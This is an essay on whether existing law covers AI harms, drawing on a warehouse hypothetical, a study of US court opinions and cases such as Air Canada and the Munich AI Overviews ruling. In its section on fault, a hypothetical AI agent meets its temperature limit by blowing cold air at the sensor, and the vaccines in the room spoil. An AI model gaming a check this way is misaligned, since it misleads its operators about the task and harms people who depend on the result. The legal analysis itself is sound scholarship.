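# When existing law and ethics are no longer enough for AI

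## What it means for existing law to fail

Many laws apply to artificial intelligence (AI) although they were made for other reasons. These existing laws include the rules of negligence, contract, consumer protection and criminal law. A company that sells a faulty AI product can be taken to the same courts as one that sells faulty ladders, and someone who uses a chatbot to swindle people commits fraud. An AI-specific rule, by contrast, is a statute, regulation or legal doctrine made for AI systems in particular. How many AI-specific rules a country needs depends largely on whether, and where, existing law fails. The same goes for the ethical norms behind the law, such as the norm that people should make good the damage they carelessly cause.

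In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a warehouse company rents out refrigerated rooms. It puts an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or buying things) in charge of the building's controls. The facilities manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. One Saturday, when power is expensive, the agent lets a room warm up for nine hours, and a cheesemaker who rents the room loses $60,000 of stock. The company that made the agent (the developer) didn't want this, and neither did the warehouse company that put it to work (the deployer) or the manager who instructed it (the user).

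The cheesemaker can seek compensation under long-established law. If the warehouse promised to keep the room at 4°C, it broke a contract, and it usually makes no difference whether a person, a thermostat or an AI agent let the temperature rise. If the cheese instead belonged to a wholesaler who had no contract with the warehouse, the wholesaler could sue under tort law, which lets people who have suffered harm seek compensation from the person responsible. The usual claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court would ask whether a careful operator would have given an agent control of the cooling without a temperature limit or an alarm. It would also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected harm of this kind. Spoiled food is a highly foreseeable result of letting a cold room warm up.

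The outcome of a claim against the developer is harder to predict, because it may depend on whether software is a product. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from a defective product, often under strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was at fault. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, lists the status of software among the puzzles that software created for courts. When an error in a medical program injures a patient, classifying the program as a product suggests strict liability, while classifying it as a service suggests negligence. The same choice could decide how much the owner of the cheese has to prove.

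Criminal law, under which the state prosecutes and punishes, mostly doesn't apply, because nobody meant any harm. But the shop that sold the spoiled cheese might still be convicted. Brownsword recounts in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) that, from the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts accepted that sellers of adulterated food could be convicted without proof of intent or negligence. The remaining branch is regulation. Much of it is advance regulation, which imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, licensing, reporting or audits. Such rules for food storage would bind the warehouse regardless of what ran its compressors.

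Existing law therefore covers the loss, with some doubt about the developer's share. Damages compensate the cheesemaker, and the prospect of paying them deters other warehouses from going without an alarm. The law can also prevent such losses by requiring inspections, a limiter that the agent cannot override, or human oversight, which means that a person can monitor, correct or stop the AI system.

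Law can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A warehouse company with few assets may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court would award. Its victims then aren't fully compensated, and the threat of a lawsuit gave the company less reason to be careful. Prevention also has drawbacks, which people sometimes refuse to accept. Brownsword describes an American proposal for cars that would not move unless the occupants wore seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives a year. The proposal failed in 1974, largely because members of Congress regarded the inside of a private car as private space.

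### When the facts under a rule change

The complaint that law cannot keep up with technology is old and mostly exaggerated. Bennett Moses wrote in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) that legal problems stemming from technological change are "relatively rare and quite specific". A Massachusetts court, for example, had little difficulty deciding whether a name at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had already accepted a typed name at the end of a telegram. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard likewise think that most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time. These are generalisations from examples rather than counts, but they justify expecting anyone who says that a rule has failed to explain how.

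*Recurring Dilemmas* offers four answers, which Bennett Moses draws from railways, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), computers and the internet.

A new technology may create pressure for special rules by making possible something that a legislature wants to ban, restrict or encourage. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images or recordings that pass for real ones, had this effect. Virginia banned their use for nonconsensual pornography in the summer of 2019, and California and China adopted their own bans that autumn. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) treats these bans as an example of lawmakers focusing on the most vivid use of a technology, when fabricated text might prove more useful for political disinformation. Such pressure is weak evidence that existing law has failed, because legislators can feel it even when harassment or defamation law already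 covers the conduct.

The next problem Bennett Moses identifies is uncertainty, such as whether the warehouse's agent is a product or a service. A new thing may fit no legal category, fit two at once, or split a category that used to be single. After IVF, "mother" could mean the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth, and computer-generated works have made "author" ambiguous in a similar way. A legislator who bans vehicles from a park can state in advance whether roller skates count, but cannot rule on machines that nobody has imagined. So uncertainty about AI doesn't show that earlier lawmakers drafted badly, and better drafting now will not eliminate it.

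Rules may also cover too much or too little. Crootof and Ard point to American requirements that commercial trucks stop for at least ten hours a day so the driver can rest, and that brakes be within the driver's reach. Neither makes much sense for a truck with no driver. The same rules may also lack safety requirements for how a human and a self-driving system hand control to each other.

Finally, a rule may become obsolete because people stop doing the thing it regulates, the facts that justified it change, or the cost of breaking or enforcing it rises or falls sharply. In *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001), the economist and law professor David Friedman gave an AI example of a change in cost. Police labour was then the main limit on wiretapping, because somebody had to listen. Friedman predicted that speech-to-text software would let police tap hundreds of thousands of phones at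 once, with a computer passing on only the calls that met its criteria. The expense that had kept wiretaps rare would be gone, even though the wording of the warrant rules had not changed. Police might even argue that they needed no warrant until a human listened.

The most complete example of a failed rule in this literature comes from nineteenth-century railways. In 1842 an American court held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job, partly because it reasoned that they were best placed to prevent accidents. Engineers later invented power brakes and automatic couplers. Installing them was up to the railway companies, which had little incentive to do so because the law left the cost of injuries with the workers. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made the equipment mandatory and barred employers who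 did not install it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk. Few claims about AI come with everything available here: the purpose of the rule (safety), the fact it rested on (workers control the risk), the change in that fact, and figures showing that companies were not behaving as the purpose required.

Friedman's classification is slightly different. Technology can make a rule easier or harder to break or enforce, as with wiretaps. It can change the facts that justify a rule, as with railway brakes. And it can change facts that lawmakers took for granted without stating them, so that legal categories stop making sense. Friedman's example is legal personhood, where existing law assumes that each person has one well-defined identity. If a program counted as a person, it could run as a thousand identical copies, and nobody could say which copy owned the property or committed the crime.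 Courts can avoid this problem by dealing only with the people behind a program, but Friedman expected that to become unworkable if machines ever became the functional equals of humans.

The same essay contains a warning about the claim that existing law already "covers" AI. A broad enough rule never needs replacing, but it may give people too little guidance. Telling judges to define parentage in whatever way best serves the child would settle every dispute that reproductive technology raises, but nobody could predict the results at a reasonable cost. Bennett Moses imagines a statute requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life, which would apply to every future car but probably wouldn't change how any of them were designed. Negligence is less broad than these rules but can have a similar problem. "Reasonable care" doesn't mention any technology, which is why it applied so easily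 to the warehouse, but with a new kind of machine it may take years of cases before anyone knows what reasonable care involves. For existing law to be enough, its rules must not only apply to an AI system but also keep producing compensation, deterrence or prevention at a cost people can bear.

### Old categories and present purposes

Crootof and Ard separate these issues by the kind of uncertainty a dispute involves. An application uncertainty is about whether a rule applies at all, such as whether a speed limit covers a self-driving car. A normative uncertainty is about whether applying the rule serves any purpose. If the speed limit exists because human drivers react slowly, it may be pointless for a machine with faster reactions, but if it exists to save fuel, it makes as much sense as ever. An institutional uncertainty is about who should decide. Courts can extend the old rule but have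 no general power to write a new one, legislatures lack technical expertise, and a road-safety agency has more expertise in roads than in robotics.

Within application uncertainty, they distinguish gaps, where perhaps no law applies, from overlaps, where several laws apply and may conflict. A houseboat can be seen as a gap or an overlap in a country with one set of rules for houses and another for boats. So can a "smart" speaker that stops working when its maker switches off the online service, because it may be a good, a service or some new hybrid, and the buyer's warranty may depend on which. People who want a new statute have reason to call such cases gaps, and people who would rather clarify the old ones have reason to call them overlaps, so both words deserve some skepticism.

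Brownsword contrasts two ways of thinking about such cases. A "coherentist" cares about the consistency of legal doctrine and tries hard to fit new things into existing categories. Faced with the warehouse's agent, a coherentist would ask whether it is more like an employee or more like a thermostat. A "regulatory-instrumentalist" asks what policy the rule should serve and whether it works, and will readily write a new rule if that would work better. An instrumentalist would ask who could have kept the cheese cold most cheaply, and what would get them to do it. Judges and litigators tend towards the coherentist style, legislators and policy-makers towards the instrumentalist one. In the later book *Law 3.0*, Brownsword calls these styles Law 1.0 and Law 2.0, and uses Law 3.0 for the approach of people who would skip the rule and build in a technical fix, such as a cold room that cannot warm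 up.

The two approaches can disagree about whether the law has failed. A court might classify the agent as a tool, consistent with precedent, and the resulting rule might still not make anyone more careful. A strict coherentist would see nothing wrong with that. Compensating, deterring and preventing are purposes, so a test of failure that relies on them is instrumentalist. A reader who values consistency for its own sake will find fewer failures than someone applying this test.

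Even a clear failure of existing law doesn't show whether the rule should become stricter or looser. According to Crootof and Ard, an accident victim in early tort litigation mainly had to prove causation. When industrial machinery began injuring people in great numbers, courts made it harder to sue by also requiring proof of fault, possibly to protect young industries. Brownsword describes the opposite change, in which fault-based liability proved unsuitable for industrial accidents and stricter forms developed to help claimants, along with some immunities to protect new enterprises. Showing that AI has upset the assumptions of tort law therefore doesn't establish whether developers should pay more or less.

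A failed rule does not always call for a statute, either. Courts once admitted a business record as evidence, without calling its author, only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals, so the rule excluded good evidence. Many courts changed it themselves. Bennett Moses concludes that we should aim for a legal system whose courts, agencies and law-reform bodies can keep adjusting, since no single statute will remain suitable. GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* goes further and attributes the past decade's disappointments to outdated assumptions about how law operates rather than to law itself. That seems right for cases like the business records, but it is less convincing where courts had the chance to fix a rule and didn't, as with the railways, where the remedy had to come from Congress.

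Liu and colleagues count a use of AI as "legal disruption" only if it could displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort how the legal system functions. Disruption starts with what they call an affordance, a new possibility for action. The technology may make possible something people already wanted to do, people may discover a use nobody had noticed, or a norm may be the only thing holding them back. The disruptive moment comes when someone acts on the possibility and the legal system treats the result as a problem. The law may then be developed, displaced or destroyed. Crootof and Ard see no need to single out some technologies as disruptive, because any technology can produce all the uncertainties they identify as its uses change. Liu and colleagues' threshold seems too high for deciding when existing law is no longer enough. The railway workers'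 case would arguably fall below it because the foundations of tort law survived, even though the rule was failing the people it was supposed to keep safe.

### Gaps, weak enforcement and dislike

DiMatteo, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the common view that existing concepts such as agency, contract, property and trust will be flexible enough to deal with abuses in the early stages of AI's development, and that specialised regulation will become necessary "at some point in time". DiMatteo does not say when, or what would trigger the change. This makes the thesis hard to dispute and almost impossible to test, since in any given year one can say that the early stages aren't over. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) suggests a better approach, which is to examine how, when and why particular uses of AI change what people do. We would then be looking for the conditions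 under which existing law fails rather than a date. But we would still need to define failure, and people use the same words for quite different complaints.

A rule has a gap when it leaves out conduct that its purpose plainly includes. Crootof and Ard give the example of experts who considered whether the ban on attacking civilian objects in war protects civilian data. The experts concluded that data is not an "object" because it is neither visible nor tangible. On that reading, the ban protects a bank branch but not the bank's digital records.

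An enforcement gap exists when conduct is unlawful but the victim gets no redress because she cannot find the wrongdoer, prove the case or collect the money. Friedman wondered how anyone would sue a defendant whose name, face and continent they did not know. Crootof and Ard class weak enforcement as one form of a rule that covers too little. The victim may well see no difference between weak enforcement and a rule that is too narrow, but the remedies differ, because a new prohibition does not help someone whose existing claim would succeed if she could identify the defendant.

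Existing law has not failed merely because someone dislikes the result. The cheesemaker has her money and the next warehouse has fitted an alarm, so the rule has worked, even though the warehouse company may think it unfair to pay for a decision that none of its staff made. The company is in effect proposing that someone else should bear the loss, which might be a good proposal.

The line between a law that fails and one that someone dislikes is blurrier than the example suggests. As Crootof and Ard point out, whether a rule looks ineffective depends on what one takes its purpose to be, so anyone who dislikes a rule can call it a failure by picking a suitable purpose. Governments also disagree about purposes. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong forum post, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "adequate" AI regulation partly to competing values,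 with the European Union putting rights first, the United States innovation and China state control. The technology itself can also change values, which is why Hopster and Maas, in *The technology triad* (2023), want to study values, technology and regulation together. The railway case suggests that a partial safeguard is to establish the rule's purpose from its own history before looking at AI, and only then to look for the changed fact and its effect on how people behave.

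A failure condition is a fact about AI or its use that, if true, stops an existing rule from working, either because the rule no longer covers the harm or because nobody can enforce it. Six possible conditions are worth checking against actual cases: harm that nobody could have predicted, AI systems that outperform the people meant to judge and supervise them, agents that break the law without any human wrongdoer, people who use AI to do harm, users and companies that opt out of the rules, and losses too large or too widely spread for lawsuits to deter.

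## How courts apply old rules to AI, and which harms they miss

American federal courts are a useful place to look for failures of existing law, because the United States has no general federal statute on AI and its judges explain their decisions in published opinions. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute. In April 2026 they searched the government's free online repository for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept the opinions that used either term in the first ten pages. This gave them 727, the oldest from 2006. One of the researchers read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559.

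The team built its list of dispute types by reading five random batches of ten opinions and revising the list after each batch. GPT-5, a language model, then labelled the rest. As a check, two people labelled another 50 opinions by hand, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Type of dispute | Opinions (of 559) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A party files court papers written with AI |
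| Intellectual property | 135 | Authors object that a company trained a model on their books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | An app stores scans of users' faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | A railway relies on automated track monitoring instead of fences |
| Justice and equity | 22 | Hiring software allegedly screens out people over 40 |
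| Anti-competition | 18 | A platform allegedly builds AI into its products to keep out rivals |

The largest group of opinions is mostly about litigants and lawyers using AI badly, so it provides little evidence of harm elsewhere. A corporation was the defendant in 265 of the other 342 opinions. Judges decided these disputes mainly with doctrines that predate AI. The number of AI-related opinions has more than doubled since 2023, so plaintiffs evidently think the old doctrines are worth trying.

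Many of these cases were not hard, though. In 136 of the 342 opinions, the judge never specified what sort of AI was involved. In many of the consumer protection cases, the defendant had boasted about AI. For example, the Federal Trade Commission sued a business called Click Profit over unsubstantiated claims that it used AI to find profitable products for online sellers. False advertising law can deal with that as easily as with a false claim about a team of expert buyers.

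Court opinions on harmful conduct are a better test, and AI sometimes makes claims over such conduct easier to bring. Passengers suing Uber over sexual assaults alleged that the company's machine-learning model had flagged a ride as high-risk, and that Uber neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger. A company that had such a warning will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

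### Incidents without a matching case

Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with a March 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database to see what courts might be missing. The database is a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Each incident has a label from a taxonomy of AI risks, and one researcher matched those labels to the dispute types.

The biggest mismatch was in the category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which contained 261 incidents (26.42% of the total) and had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Another 84 incidents (8.50%) involved disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale, also with no clear counterpart. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 147 incidents (14.88%), but only 22 of the 559 opinions (about 4%) were about justice and equity. That share is still only about 6% without the 217 opinions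 about legal proceedings. Intellectual property had the opposite mismatch, with 135 opinions but only two incidents in the closest category.

The taxonomy sorts incidents by what went wrong with the technology, while courts sort disputes by the kind of claim. If an automated system misjudges the state of a railway track and somebody gets hurt, the incident would probably be classed as a system failure in the database and as negligence in court. Some of the 261 incidents may therefore have counterparts among the 38 harmful-conduct opinions, but nobody knows how many, because the researchers compared totals and did not trace individual incidents into court. This means the figures don't show that a quarter of AI harms cannot be taken to court. A study that followed a few hundred incidents individually would be much more informative.

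The sample has other limits. The search would miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", so it may well have left out some discrimination cases. The study covers only federal courts, although state courts hear most American personal-injury claims. It also relies on written opinions, which leaves out claims that settled early or were never filed. Harms from generative AI may be too recent to have reached federal judges in large numbers.

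The mismatch for discrimination is more convincing than the one for safety failures, because the two discrimination categories describe roughly the same thing. The mismatch for disinformation is also easy to believe, because a false story that slightly misleads a million people may not injure any of them in a way that a court would recognise.

### Filters that end a case early

Yu and Hutson attribute much of the mismatch to rules that can end a lawsuit before the court considers whether the AI caused any harm. They illustrate this with cases but don't report how often each rule has this effect.

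To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of her own, and negligence law usually requires actual harm. Someone who only fears that a facial recognition system will misidentify her next year would have trouble suing now, and an AI system that nearly causes a disaster may leave no one with a claim. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (September 2026), lawyers answered "not so fast" to the question of whether anyone can sue to stop AI before it threatens humanity, if the executives of AI companies believe that it could.

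A court also needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. In the United States, this can depend on the defendant's contacts with the place where the plaintiff sues. Defendants often argue that they have too few contacts there, and this argument is more likely to succeed when a company in one place runs a service that harms someone in another. Even if the court has jurisdiction, an arbitration clause in the terms of service may require the dispute to go to a private arbitrator.

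Online platforms have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a provider is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs sued over terrorist attacks and argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively recommended content linked to the attacks. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the recommendations had contributed to the harm. Yu and Hutson found 27 court opinions in lawsuits against platforms over AI-driven systems such as recommendation, ranking or content moderation, and they report that defendants regularly raise this defence.

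An old statute that gives platforms immunity blocked the claims in *Force*. Congress passed it when online services mostly displayed what other people wrote, and it is fair to ask whether the statute's purpose extends to an algorithm that chooses what to promote. But the court never got to apply negligence law, so negligence law did not fail here. A new duty of care for recommendation systems would achieve nothing unless Congress also narrowed the immunity.

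The last filter is proof of intent. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a person who claims that a public body violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection must show that it meant to discriminate, not just that its actions had a disproportionate effect on one group. Intent is very hard to prove when a model has picked up a pattern from its training data without anyone choosing it. Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, also lets workers challenge a practice because of its disproportionate effect, whatever the employer intended. Yu and Hutson's claim that courts often require proof of intent under Title VII is therefore too broad. Intent is a bigger obstacle for someone suing a welfare office over its software than for someone suing an employer. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and her circumstances may differ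 too much from those of other applicants for a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together.

These filters influence what people sue about. An Illinois statute lets people sue companies for collecting biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. Of the 25 opinions on biometric identification, 23 involved privacy. Someone misidentified by a facial recognition system may find it easier to sue over the collection of her scan than over the mistake. Yu and Hutson conclude that the law gives companies more reason to improve their disclosures and consent forms than their results. This seems right, and it means that many lawsuits over a technology can do little to deter its worst effects.

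### Old rules that worked

Courts can give little weight to the novelty of AI once they reach the substance of a case. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a 2024 dispute in which Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It lost, because a company is as responsible for what its chatbot tells customers as for the rest of its website. Schneier adds that if companies could disown their chatbots' mistakes but not their employees', they would have a reason to replace employees with chatbots even where the chatbots were worse.

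In the most important recent example, a German court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), two related publishing companies complained about what Google showed in January 2026 to people who searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested this search to anyone who typed the name. The overview linked the publisher to fraud, subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed in information about other firms that had nothing to do with the publishers.

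The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on February 10 had produced a similar text.

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers". A search engine that lists other people's pages has generally been an indirect one, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that its AI Overviews deserved the same treatment, but a Munich court held it directly liable. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave victims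 of such false claims without a remedy. Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the overview read as a complete statement and gave no sign of being unreliable.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) highlights how the Munich court handled the special protection for search engines. Earlier judges had spared search engines from broad monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court observed that people can use the internet without AI summaries, since ordinary links already let them find their way around. Crootof and Ard would call this resolving a normative uncertainty, because the court asked what the protection was for before deciding whether to extend it.

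The court relied on the German Civil Code's general provisions on unlawful injury and a company's right to its reputation, rather than on any AI-specific rule. It held that the European Union's AI Act did not apply because the Act offered the publishers at most a complaint to a regulator, in addition to remedies they already had. Data protection law did not help because it protects human beings, and the publishers are companies. On May 28 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation.

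The Munich ruling was an interim injunction, not an award of damages, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. A Berlin court took a different view on June 1, when it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims about AI-generated search results. It reasoned that users understand that the summaries draw on other people's websites and that Google merely supplies the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favors the Berlin approach, partly because making providers liable for every output could lead them to suppress too much.

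The different kinds of claim explain some of this disagreement but probably not all of it. Vetrugno notes that a higher court in Hamm had already found a similar duty under unfair-competition law, in a ruling open to appeal at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno's view that German courts are converging on liability is premature given the Berlin decision. Still, a later case went the same way as Munich. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a doctor who discovered on August 28 that Google's AI Mode attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He wrote to Google that day, and Google declined to act. By mid-October a court in Aachen had prohibited the false answers.

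An American plaintiff with a similar complaint lost in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case about false statements ChatGPT produced about a public figure. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, explain that the court did not think a reasonable reader would take the output as fact, given OpenAI's repeated disclaimers. It also found that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious. The outcome differed from the one in Munich partly because ChatGPT's output came with prominent warnings and partly because the law is different. A German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault, but American defamation law generally requires fault, and a higher degree of it when the plaintiff is a public figure. Walters lost under a rule that long predates AI and was designed to favour speakers. Whether the rule failed here depends on whether its reasons for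 protecting speakers also apply to a company whose product generates the text.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a harder case, the plaintiff in a wrongful-death suit alleged that a companion chatbot had encouraged self-harm and lacked adequate safeguards. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims for negligence and failure to warn to proceed. The court was also cautious at that stage about treating the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, a finding that might have ended the case. The parties then agreed to settle, although the settlement was not yet final by April 2026. A settlement can compensate a family and frighten other companies, but it does not establish how much care the maker of a companion chatbot legally owes its users.

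Chelle and Ahmad think liability is clearest in employment discrimination. They cite the federal anti-discrimination agency's settlement with iTutorGroup over its hiring software, in which the company paid money and agreed to reforms. The case shows that an agency can apply old discrimination law to an employer's use of software, but a settlement doesn't bind other employers.

### Can courts act before regulators do?

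*Untangling AI Liability*, a 2026 article by the American tort scholars Abraham and Sharkey, makes the most developed argument for relying on courts. It responds to colleagues who think that AI's "black box" defeats tort law. Often nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output, and these colleagues doubt that a court could then decide whether anyone was to blame.

Abraham and Sharkey argue that conventional tort principles, or slightly modified ones, can resolve many of the problems that self-driving cars and chatbots raise, because most of tort law doesn't require an explanation of what happened inside the model. In negligence and product liability cases, courts can examine the company's conduct or the product's design rather than the machine's state of mind. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug, a court can ask what testing a reasonable company would have done, or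 whether a safer design was available. The Air Canada and Munich cases support this argument. In both, it was enough to know what the system had told people and who had made it available to them.

Abraham and Sharkey think a different problem is more serious. Over several centuries, tort law has moved from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. They believe AI needs the reverse, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or a statute applying according to the setting and the type of harm. They expect any single rule for all AI to work badly in most cases, whether it treats AI as a product, treats it as a service or grants it immunity like that of Section 230. This is sensible, but if the right rule depends on the application, somebody has to litigate each one, and courts may disagree. The Munich and Berlin courts described much the same kind of search summary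 in nearly opposite ways within a week.

*Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, the title of a November 2026 podcast with Abraham and Sharkey, is accurate about speed. The doctor in Aachen got his injunction within seven weeks of discovering the problem, and the publishers in Munich got theirs about four months after the search they complained of. By contrast, American legislatures considered 1,080 AI-related bills in 2025, and Chelle and Ahmad report that most did not become law. Suits over injuries or deaths take longer than these German cases, which were unusually quick because the plaintiffs wanted false text removed and could prove their case with a screenshot.

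Courts that act first can still work alongside regulators. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) uses medical products as a model. Their manufacturers face both federal regulation and product liability, and the two inform each other. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Marcus complains that people on the "technolibertarian right", including some politicians and investors, support liability for AI companies and then treat it as an argument against regulating them. Abraham and Sharkey's reasoning doesn't support that inference, since they expect legislation to supply the right rule in some settings.

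The mismatch between incidents and opinions may limit their argument, which mainly concerns what a court can do after it reaches the merits. Many of the obstacles that Yu and Hutson describe come earlier, so a court that could handle a black-box AI system may never hear the case.

The 261 safety failures are the largest group but the least troubling for Abraham and Sharkey. When such a failure injures someone, the obvious claims are negligence and product liability, and many of the resulting lawsuits would be in state courts that the study did not cover. Discrimination is more of a problem because, although the law already prohibits much of it, victims may not know about it or be able to prove it. A duty to test hiring software and disclose the results would probably do more to close this enforcement gap than a new right to sue. Disinformation at scale often causes no individual a recognised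 injury, and letting courts choose among several liability rules doesn't change that.

Courts can also miss risks that have not yet injured anyone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that tort law governs at least the most advanced models for now, because advance regulation of their development and release is "anemic". But he considers tort liability inadequate for this task and in certain respects "actively perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks during development. The standing and actual-harm requirements partly support this view. A court could order compensation after a model caused a serious accident, but a developer that narrowly avoided the same accident would usually face no plaintiff and might never have to explain to anyone outside the company what went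 wrong.

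## Fault and causation when nobody could predict the harm

To succeed in negligence, a victim whose case survives the early filters must still show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss is of a kind for which courts award damages. An AI system that learns from data, and that nobody can fully explain, makes each of these harder to prove. Sometimes better evidence would not help, because everybody took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

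In another version of the refrigerated warehouse example, the agent has a temperature limit and the room holds $1 million of vaccines that belong to a wholesaler. After months of operation, the agent finds that it can cheaply keep the temperature sensor's reading within the limit by blowing cold air at the sensor. The rest of the room warms up and the vaccines spoil. Nobody at the developer or the warehouse company had seen an agent do this. Under its contract with the warehouse company, the wholesaler can recover only a small amount, so it sues the developer.

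### Duty and breach

The wholesaler can easily establish that it was owed a duty of care. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe reasonable care to those it might affect, and vaccines are physical property. The clinics that had to cancel appointments and lost income would probably recover nothing. As Ramakrishnan explains, American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, such as a special relationship between the parties. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), for example, accountants who had carelessly prepared an audit report were not liable in negligence to a lender who relied on it.

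The same rule would protect a developer whose poorly tested sales agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan compares this developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. Someone who trades on the parrot's remarks and loses money has no claim against the owner, and existing doctrine treats the developer the same way. Liability for emotional harm is similarly limited, so a child distressed by a chatbot's sexualised conversation may have no claim either. In both cases, the developer could owe nothing even if it had expected exactly what happened.

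Unpredictability matters most for breach. American courts often judge care by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the vaccines were worth $1 million, and the developer could have paid engineers $40,000 to monitor the agent and catch the trick in time. If the true probability of losing the vaccines was 10%, the expected loss was $100,000, and the developer should have monitored. But courts judge a developer by what it could have known. If a reasonable developer could have foreseen a probability of only 1%, the foreseeable expected loss was $10,000, less than the cost of monitoring. The developer would therefore not be negligent, and the wholesaler would bear the whole $1 million loss.

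The verdict depends on whether a reasonable estimate of the probability of harm was above or below 4%, where the expected loss equals the cost of monitoring. Few people could defend such an estimate for a new kind of agent. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) considers the formula extremely difficult to apply to AI at present, because nobody agrees on what precautions are available, how likely harm is or how severe it would be.

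Whether an estimate is reasonable also depends on how thoroughly the developer investigated. Suppose it saw a 20% chance that its agent was a dangerous type, which had a 10% probability of ruining the stock, and an 80% chance that it was a safer type, which had a 1% probability. The overall probability is 2.8%, still too low to justify monitoring. But a $5,000 test would have revealed the type. In the dangerous case, monitoring saves $60,000 on average (the $100,000 expected loss minus the $40,000 cost). Since that case has a 20% chance, the test is worth $12,000, more than its price. A court that understood this could find the developer negligent for failing to test.

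The wholesaler would first have to discover that such a test existed and find an expert to confirm it. Ramakrishnan thinks independent experts will be hard to find, because many of the organisations that test the leading AI companies' models both employ former staff of those companies and depend on the companies for access. If a developer's tests reveal a danger and it releases the system anyway, plaintiffs can use the test records to seek punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore give a company a reason not to test for dangers.

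Scholars disagree about whether unpredictability is a good defence. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot apply to behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system at all may be the careless act. He cites an English case in which Lord Reid thought that people should not play cricket on a ground if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. He also looked at how AI developers had answered complaints about a model's dangerous behaviour, and found none that called the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

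This is good evidence of how company lawyers expect juries to react, but weaker evidence about novel failures, since many of the early lawsuits are about chatbots and suicide, and OpenAI says it had tested for risks to users' mental health. Lord Reid's reasoning applies only when the risk looks substantial at the time of release. A 1% chance of losing some vaccines may not look substantial if the agent saves warehouses a lot of electricity.

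### Cause and damage

The wholesaler can probably show that the agent ruined the vaccines, because the control logs record what it did. Showing that the developer's carelessness ruined them is harder. If the developer skipped its usual two weeks of testing, the wholesaler must prove that the testing would have prevented the loss. But an agent that took months to find the trick might have behaved perfectly during those two weeks, in which case the developer's carelessness would not have caused the loss. Weil treats the need to prove this link as another reason to prefer strict liability.

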